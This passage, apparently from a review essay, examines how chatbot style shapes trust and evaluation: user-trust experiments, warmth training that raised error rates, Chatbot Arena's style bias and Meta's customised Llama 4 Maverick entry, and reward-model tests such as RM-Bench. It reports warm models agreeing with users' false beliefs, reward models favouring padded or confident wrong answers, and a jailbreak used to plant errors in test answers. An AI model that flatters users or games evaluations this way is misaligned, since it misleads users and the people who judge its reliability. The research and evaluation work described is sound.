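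Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or recognise emotions. A chatbot that talks like a person makes this assumption less likely to come to mind. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, they instead attributed the effect to a feeling that someone is present in the conversation. Both explanations could be true, but the change suggests that the effect on trust is better established than the reason for it.

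Every participant received misinformation, so the experiment can't show whether conversational wording makes people worse at telling true advice from false. Such wording might raise trust in all advice equally, which would still do harm when the advice is wrong but would help when a reader wrongly distrusts good advice.

A friendlier manner doesn't always increase belief in errors. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and found that politeness made them less likely to believe a chatbot's errors. Politeness differs from conversational wording, and a courteous chatbot may be easier to disagree with than a chummy one. In a test with 24 people, Aalborg University researchers varied whether a chatbot sounded certain and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". Participants generally found confident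 answers more credible, but some became suspicious when the chatbot sounded too sure of itself and couldn't back up its answer.

### Warnings and buttons for checking

Liao and Sundar also tested whether an interface could counteract misplaced trust. They divided 477 people into four groups of roughly 120. The first saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The second had to click a button to verify the answer before going on, the third could choose whether to click it, and the fourth had no way to verify the answer.

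McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that trust fell only among people who clicked the icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

People who choose to check may have been more sceptical from the start. For example, half the readers might rate any answer 5 out of 7, while the other, more sceptical half rate it 3. If only the sceptics click the button to check, their average rating will be two points lower than everyone else's, even if they learn nothing from it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gives some support for this explanation. It found that some people using chatbots to search for information always checked the facts and others never did, and that the decision depended on characteristics of the user.

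Comparing the group that had to click with the group without a button would avoid this problem. People were randomly assigned to these groups, so both should contain a similar share of sceptics, and a difference in average trust would be due to the check. But McVerry does not separate those who had to click from those who chose to. He also writes that users who could verify the information were more sceptical. If he means everyone who had a button, including those who ignored it, the check probably did have an effect of its own.

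Even then, the button may not have made anyone more critical in general. It let people see whether evidence supported the answer, and because all the answers were false, an accurate check would reduce trust in them. People could lose trust after seeing that result without learning to doubt fluent answers. Such a tool is only as reliable as the evidence it shows, and it can't help the half of users who don't click.

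A much larger experiment also found that knowing whether an answer is correct matters more than cues on the screen. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with or without sources or a statement of the AI's confidence. Both kinds of indicator changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct, which nobody tells them in everyday use. The indicators are also hard to interpret. People disagreed about what an AI's confidence means, and they worried about whether the sources were reliable and how much effort it would take to check them.

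### How far people defer to wrong advice

Chatbots' style can do only limited harm if people rarely rely on them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how readily people accept advice that is almost always wrong. They did not vary how the advice was presented, so their results show how much people defer to AI but not how much of that deference is due to fluent wording.

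In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time. Newer models often answered most of them correctly, so the experiments don't measure how reliable chatbots are.

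When accuracy earned no money, people without the AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that recorded it. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of questions without the AI and 6% with it. The total number of correct answers fell with the AI, so some people must have given up an answer that was right or that they would have worked out.

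In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The payments made participants with access to the AI consult it less and answer more accurately, but they still did badly. In the second of these experiments, which repeated the payment rule before every question, paid participants with the AI answered 16% of questions correctly and declined 8%, losing an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

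Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. They also list other possible causes, such as trust in AI or how little effort it takes to accept a suggestion. Testing the first explanation would require giving people the same wrong answer in fluent and clumsy versions.

People may even prefer a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would train the chatbot to promote conspiracy theories. Telling the model to give only accurate information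 made it far less effective at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the effect.

### Warmth training and accuracy

A chatbot's style can affect its accuracy as well as what readers believe. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training a model to sound warmer can make it wrong more often.

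Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They asked for empathy, reassurance and the tone of a close friend, but also told GPT-4o to keep every factual detail and add as little as possible, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

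Before and after this training, the models answered questions with known answers on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, such as that the user was feeling down, or a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm models made more errors in all these conditions:

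| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. That range must describe particular models and conditions, since none of these averages comes near the top of it. Even the smaller figure is large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% on the four tests. Errors on plain questions rose by about 60% on average relative to those rates.

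Some of the errors involve agreeing with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. Other errors occurred when the user had not stated a false belief. When asked whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat, the warm version of the larger Llama model said it was glad the user had asked and that many of them "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

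Another reply from the earlier paper would pass a test that only checks the main answer. When asked which country Yves Saint Laurent was born in, the warm Qwen model correctly said Algeria, but added as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Oran and went to Paris as a teenager.

### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations in a cold style, concise and without emotion. These models did about as well as the original models or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. This comparison also helps rule out factual mistakes in the warm replies as the cause of the warm models' errors. Ibrahim and colleagues had checked only 50 of the warm replies against the original replies, so they could easily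 have missed a small share of altered facts. But according to the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes would mostly have carried over to the cold training data, where they did no comparable harm.

The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Apparently the models still had much of the knowledge they needed but used it less reliably in conversation.

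Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Many companies make this easy change when they set up a chatbot. Still, the cold and warm styles may have differed in more than warmth, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment also didn't test training for accuracy and warmth together, which large developers can do. Its results apply most directly to small companies that adapt an existing model for companionship or counselling.

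Warmth can make a chatbot wrong more often, and it may also make readers less likely to notice. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth made people agree more with incorrect answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong and its users believe half of those answers, leaving them with 10 false beliefs. If warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points, they would have about 14. If it also led them to believe 60% of the wrong answers, they would have more than 16. The 50% and 60% are invented, but the two effects would multiply whatever the numbers.

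Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and error might go together. People who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone, and a model trained on human writing could learn warmth and these habits together. Or raters may reward warmth over correctness, so that the models had already learned to agree with users when the two conflict, as GPT-4o did in an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Training on replies that disagree kindly, such as those of skilled therapists, might separate warmth from agreement, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave that to future work.

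## Chatbot Arena votes and the Llama 4 Maverick episode

Users' taste in style also affects which chatbots look best to the public. The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in May 2023. The site later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

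### How votes become a ranking

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows the models' names only after the vote, and votes don't count if the voter chose the models. Arena calculates scores from the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, and puts the scores on an Elo-like scale. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one.

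Unlike the crowd workers in the planted-error experiments, Arena's voters ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted, which an outside rater has to guess. But people often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, which makes a wrong one hard to recognise.

The site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models by May 2025, according to LMArena (2025). In June 2026 Arena put the total at more than 82 million. Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on very common prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and a filter for conversations where users tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025 the company has also dropped votes from users whose choices look arbitrary.

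The leading models' scores are now so close that a small bias can change their order. In early September 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese-language summary of the rankings, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and every model in the top ten with at least 1492. Under the Elo formula, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. Arena now shows this uncertainty by listing a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank.

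### Meta's experimental version

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and promoted its second-place ranking on LMArena. Testers soon reported that Maverick behaved quite differently elsewhere, even with the instructions Meta recommended. On 7 April, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Meta had acknowledged using an "experimental chat version" on LMArena.

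In a statement the next day (quoted in Willison, 2025), LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to test the downloadable version and tighten its policies.

It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder found that the model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emojis. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled training data, later gave an example in which the model was asked what time it was and replied with bold text, emojis and a bulleted list of options. It gave no direct answer, though a chatbot without a clock could say so in one sentence.

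By 12 April the downloadable version was listed separately, in 32nd place. Ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models in the middle of the table have nearly equal scores. The Decoder noted that the same table put older Qwen 2.5 models above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

LMArena already had a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, called style control. With it on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. That drop is fairly small compared with the distance to the released version's 32nd place, so length and formatting probably account for only part of the experimental version's advantage. The rest could have come from aspects of presentation that style control left out, such as a cheerful tone, or from better content. Meta didn't release the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't check whether its content was better by testing it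 on questions with known answers.

The experimental Maverick's popularity lasted beyond the first few days. LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, published in December 2025, included an example that fitted the ordinary formula, without style control, to votes released in July. The experimental Maverick came ninth, 57 points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and would have won about 42% of comparisons against it.

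Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the models' quality was uneven because the services hosting them needed several days to get their setups right. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Neither reply deals with LMArena's complaint that Meta had entered a customised model under a name that readers would take for the public one. In Meta's favour, the entry's full name ended in "Experimental", and LMArena's wording suggests that the disclosure was unclear rather than absent. The Decoder thought that other developers probably used similar methods.

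### Testing many versions in private

LMArena's May 2025 policy limits the public ranking to models that people can download or use through a public service. Companies may still test several versions of an unreleased model at once under code names, and receive the ratings privately along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised this arrangement. It found that undisclosed private testing, selective reporting of scores and unequal access to data let some companies fit their models to the site's voters. Meta alone tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4.

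Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result by luck alone. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The top score will be about 8 points too high on average. Under the 2025 policy, if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena marks the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in after release. New votes remove the inflation from luck, but if the versions differ mainly in tone and formatting, the company has still selected the style that voters like best, even if nobody trains a model on the votes.

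### Style control as an equation

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024, partly to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The ordinary ranking predicts each vote from the difference between two model scores, βA − βB. Style control adds four terms:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The z values measure how much the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. The γ coefficients measure how strongly each difference goes together with winning, and the fit estimates them at the same time as the model scores. For every feature,

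z = normalised [(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)]

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) give a value of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

The length coefficient comes from variation in the length of a model's own answers. Model A sometimes writes much more than model B and sometimes less, and the regression compares how often A wins in each case. The model scores then estimate which model would win if the answers were alike in the four features.

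LMSYS fitted the votes in three ways:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, a length coefficient of 0.249 gives the longer answer a 56.2% chance of winning when z is 1. How much longer the answer must be for z to equal 1 depends on the normalisation, which LMSYS's post does not define. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, so that z = 1 stands for a typical difference in relative length. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer twice as long as the other would win about 57% of the time. Without rescaling, it would win only 52% of the time.

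Even a few percentage points matter in this ranking. Suppose models A and B win equally often against each other, but A's answers are typically one unit longer. They tie in the ordinary ranking. With style control, A scores 0.249 lower than B, or about 43 Elo points, to offset the advantage from length. In September 2026, the top ten models were all within 15 points of each other.

The adjustment moved some models a long way in the 2024 ranking, in which several models could share a rank:

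| Model | Votes alone | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Much of GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini's standing apparently came from how their answers were presented. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it only moved from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

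### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, the month of the Maverick dispute, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They counted emojis and used a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort each chatbot's tone into five classes from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose tone was more neutral, rose.

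Length was again by far the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates don't control for model strength, so some of the difference may arise because newer and better models also wrote more cheerfully. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think these answers went to users who had asked for mockery, for instance with "Roast me", and liked getting it.

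The emoji coefficient was slightly negative, at −0.004, which doesn't fit the popular explanation that Maverick won votes with emojis. Emojis may still have had an indirect effect, because a classifier is more likely to rate an answer full of smiling faces as very positive. If so, their effect would show up in the tone terms.

### What style control misses

Long answers often contain more substance. A model that writes more because it explains each step of a calculation may deserve the extra votes, but style control attributes part of its success to length and lowers its score. LMSYS gave this example and described the analysis as observational. To separate the effects of length and format from the effect of substance, researchers would have to show voters the same content at randomly chosen lengths or in randomly chosen formats, which LMSYS hoped to do.

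In the first table, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the fit, presumably because longer answers contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient can likewise include the effect of anything correlated with length but missing from the equation, such as useful detail.

Style control also misses any surface cue that nobody has listed, such as the number of citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and found that voters preferred answers with more citations. They then had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The coefficient for voter preference was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Many voters probably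 never opened the links. These are also correlations, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways, but a developer who wanted votes would have little reason to make sure that the citations were relevant.

The effect of length also depended on the type of question. Its coefficient was 0.334 across all search votes but 0.156 when people only wanted to look up a fact, so a single coefficient adjusts too much for some questions and too little for others. In August 2025 LMArena found that style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes, and it went back to the plain formula for its search ranking while it studied the problem.

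Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a rival to Chatbot Arena, asks people to compare two answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. When it controlled for length, formatting and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

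Style control does not correct for factual errors. If two models write answers of the same length and format, but one includes more invented details, every style difference z is zero. The ranking then depends on whether voters notice the inventions. If they don't, the invented details may even win votes by making the answer more specific.

### How much of the vote is style

Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from eleven simple text features, such as word count, bold text and hedging, without using the meaning of the answers. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, Liu's model scored the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor. A measure of flattery had no significant effect.

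Stronger models may write longer answers, so Liu separately analyzed battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, style predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, and the models' identities predicted it 53% of the time. Liu concludes that the top of the ranking has become "a beauty pageant". That goes too far, because 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained, and accuracy, relevance or chance could also have influenced these votes. The coefficient for word count was also 76% lower in close battles, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of length came from better models writing more.

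### The quarrel over preference rankings

The harshest criticism comes from Surge AI, which claims that voters skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive, and that models can climb the ranking with longer answers, heavier formatting and emojis. In one of its examples, the winning answer called a 9-inch round cake pan equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan would overflow the round one. In another, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

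Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Taken literally, that would make the votes no better than random choices, which is hard to believe. The figure depends on how Surge AI chose the votes, how it treated ties and how often it disagreed about taste rather than facts. Miroyan and colleagues found less disagreement when three experts judged 100 of the search votes. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, as one would expect if 36% of voters judged as the experts did and the rest chose at random.

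Surge AI is right to worry about votes that favour length or confidence, because they don't cancel out as random votes do. It also argues that the site can't fix the problem as long as its voters are unpaid volunteers with no reason to be careful. Surge AI makes its money from paid, supervised raters, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Payment alone also doesn't guarantee careful rating, since the crowd workers who preferred flute yoga to sound advice on stress were paid.

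Arena also has a commercial interest. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue, and that its customers include the AI companies it ranks. Sacra's analysis for investors, *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, argues that this gives Arena a reason to be fair, since the service is worth buying only if people believe that nobody can buy a rank. This is a reason to avoid favouritism, but less of a reason to correct a bias that affects every company's votes.

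Arena argues that presentation is part of quality. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," it wrote in 2026, because a chatbot has to communicate well. For Arena, the real danger is a stylish answer that hides errors. This is a reasonable defence of the votes as a measure of what people enjoy reading. But companies and customers go wrong when they treat a high rank as evidence that a model is reliable. Arena's own data later showed that rank and reliability are only loosely related.

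### Arena in 2026

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factuality. Software takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. Arena fits one score per model to the votes and the factual comparisons, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

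By the launch, Arena had checked over 2 million claims. In ordinary chats, the models made about five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of them were true. That is about 65 false claims per hundred answers. Many of the errors are presumably minor, since Arena calls its own checking "very pedantic".

Popularity and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models held steady or gained, Claude and Gemini models held steady or lost, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. This is stronger evidence for the critics' main point than Surge AI's 500 votes, because it compares popularity with checked claims across many models.

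Under the rules, if only one answer contains checkable claims, that answer ties when its claims are true overall and loses when they are false. A model therefore can't lose factual points by declining to answer, but it will probably lose votes.

Averaging creates a new weakness. A one-line answer that the Empire State Building overtook the Eiffel Tower in 1931 contains nothing true about the question. The polished answer from the Eiffel Tower example makes the same mistake but adds the correct opening dates and heights of both buildings, so its average is much higher. Padding an error with easy facts would improve a model's factual score, although the reader is just as misinformed. Weighting each claim by its importance to the question would help, but someone would have to decide what is important.

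Most visitors won't see the effect of these checks, because the standard ranking still uses preference alone. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), factuality is off by default, and users have to find it in a menu of corrections.

Arena has kept adding terms to its equation as it finds new biases. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary conversations that the site turns into a comparison partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. In June it started a separate ranking for models that carry out longer tasks, using signs such as whether people download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or have to correct the model. However, people may download a file because it looks finished and discover the errors only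 when they use it.

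## Reward models tested with style set against correctness

A reward model fitted to votes like these learns the voters' preferences in presentation and applies them more consistently than they did. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A reward model that scores answers by length alone will agree with them 70% of the time without using the content, and it will be wrong whenever a long false answer is paired with a short true one.

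### How a reward model learns surface cues

The training formula favours a preference for longer answers. A model that uses only length fits the data best when it scores the longer answer 0.85 higher, which lowers the average training penalty from 0.69 (the value for guessing) to 0.61. A model that also learns something about the facts may still choose the wrong answer. If being correct adds 0.5 to an answer's score, the correct answer wins when both are equally long, but a longer false answer scores 0.35 higher than the correct one.

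Real preference data are less lopsided. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer won 56 to 63% of the pairs in open datasets. Reward models trained on such data showed a much stronger link between length and score. One likely reason is that the best fit gives every longer answer the same lead. If longer answers win 60% of the votes, that lead is about 0.4. The 40% of votes for shorter answers make the lead smaller, but they don't put any shorter answer ahead.

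*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence that correctly described the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is then raised the false sentence's score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

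### Nine pairings of the same two answers

Many tests of reward models can't detect this problem because they pair an answer from a strong chatbot with one from a weak chatbot, so the better answer is usually better presented too. RM-Bench avoids this by taking both answers from similar sources and varying their style separately.

For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and coding, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and automatic checks were used to select one correct and one incorrect attempt. The safety section includes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that only sound alarming, which it should answer.

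GPT-4o's original answers were long and formatted in Markdown, the markup behind most chatbots' headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that to make a short one. In the general questions, short answers averaged 40 tokens, while the wrong answers in Markdown averaged 489.

Three styles of the correct answer and three of the wrong one give nine pairings:

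| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The reward model passes a pairing if it gives the correct answer the higher score. In the hard pairings, the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style, so a preference for elaborate style can only lower the model's accuracy. The content is meant to be the same in all three groups, so a drop in accuracy from normal to hard comes from the style rather than harder questions.

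A reward model that always picked the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. One that ignored style would score about the same on all three. A model that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on hard without any factual knowledge, so the hard score should be read together with the easy score.

The matching isn't exact. Among the detailed plain answers to general questions, the wrong ones averaged 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so the wrong answer has a slight advantage even in some normal pairings.

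### Scores in 2024 and in 2026

Thirteen of the top twenty reward models of 2024 scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the hard pairings. They included the overall leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 28.4% on these pairings in mathematics and 30.7% in coding.

Those figures are now history:

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
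| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In 2026 Wang and colleagues still described the V2 series as state of the art at resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a language model written instructions for judging, averaged 91.5% across the three groups, close to the standard V2 model's 92.8%. General-purpose models have also become good at resisting these biases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 as an LLM judge on 500 of the questions. GPT-6 got about 90% of the hard pairings right, 1.7 points below its score on the normal ones. A Skywork reward model's score fell 16.8 points between the normal and hard pairings.

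*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes the improvement to better preference pairs. Its developers at the Chinese company Kunlun collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version didn't help, and filtering the pairs with language models raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points.

Human annotators helped more, but mainly when they could check the answers. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding guidelines and notes on what each question required raised it to 72.1, and allowing search engines and strong chatbots raised it to 74.2. This fits the planted-error experiments, in which raters who judged from the text alone missed many mistakes.

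The developers also swapped the winner and loser in pairs that had failed curation, and training on these reversed pairs improved the model further. In many of them, the original winner was presumably the worse answer.

A good score on RM-Bench is useful only if it leads to a better chatbot, and the evidence for that is thin. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the chatbots trained on them. The reward models with higher hard scores on general questions produced chatbots whose results depended less on style. On tests of mathematics, coding and safety, the correlation between the reward models' scores and the chatbots' performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). This is promising, but it is based on only four models.

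### Padded solutions to school mathematics problems

Efforts to remove length bias seem to have gone too far in some models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model, on school mathematics problems.

Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times. The test used one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then padded the correct solution with extra explanation, to an average of 477 words. A reward model should rank both correct versions above the incorrect one. If length makes no difference, it should do so as often for the padded version as for the original.

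| Reward model | Short correct beats incorrect | Padded correct beats incorrect | Padded, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually scored the padded solution higher, and that solution happened to be correct. Padding a correct solution instead made the four newer models more likely to rank an incorrect one above it, and the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell close to chance.

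This looks inconsistent with the Skywork models' high scores on RM-Bench's easy pairings, where the longer answer is correct. The newer models may penalise padding more than length. RM-Bench's long answers contain details that the short ones leave out, whereas these solutions were complete before they were padded. On ordinary answers, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rose with length (correlation 0.27). A reward model can reasonably penalise padding, but it should penalise a wrong result more. The fairly small model that wrote the padding may also have introduced some small errors, which a reward model would be right to mark down.

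### Which biases came out easily

The repair in the last column works on the list of numbers that the reward model computes from an answer just before it produces the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over padded solutions and over short ones, and took the difference as the direction in which length changes them. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the list for a new answer, the repair replaces h with

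h − (p · h) p

This removes the part of h that lies along p, leaves the rest unchanged, and requires no retraining. With the length repair, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the rate at which they ranked it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. They also usually preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. A chatbot trained on these scores would score higher by sounding certain, even when it was guessing. The same method reduced the average penalty to about zero. It also reduced position bias, a tendency to score an answer differently depending on its place in a list of options, but less reliably.

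The repair worked poorly for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right without help and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A user's suggestion can be real evidence about the answer, so a reward model can't simply ignore it, but removing the direction for agreement often removed useful agreement too. On mathematics questions that the Allen Institute model had got wrong on its own, it favoured a user's correct suggestion 96% of the time before the repair and 28% afterwards. It also favoured wrong suggestions more often after the repair, 89% of the time instead of 76%.

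The other bias that persisted was sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. It was weak on average, with correlations around 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Fein and colleagues think no single direction could capture it, because a model's style is mixed up with the content of its answers.

### What LLM judges fall for

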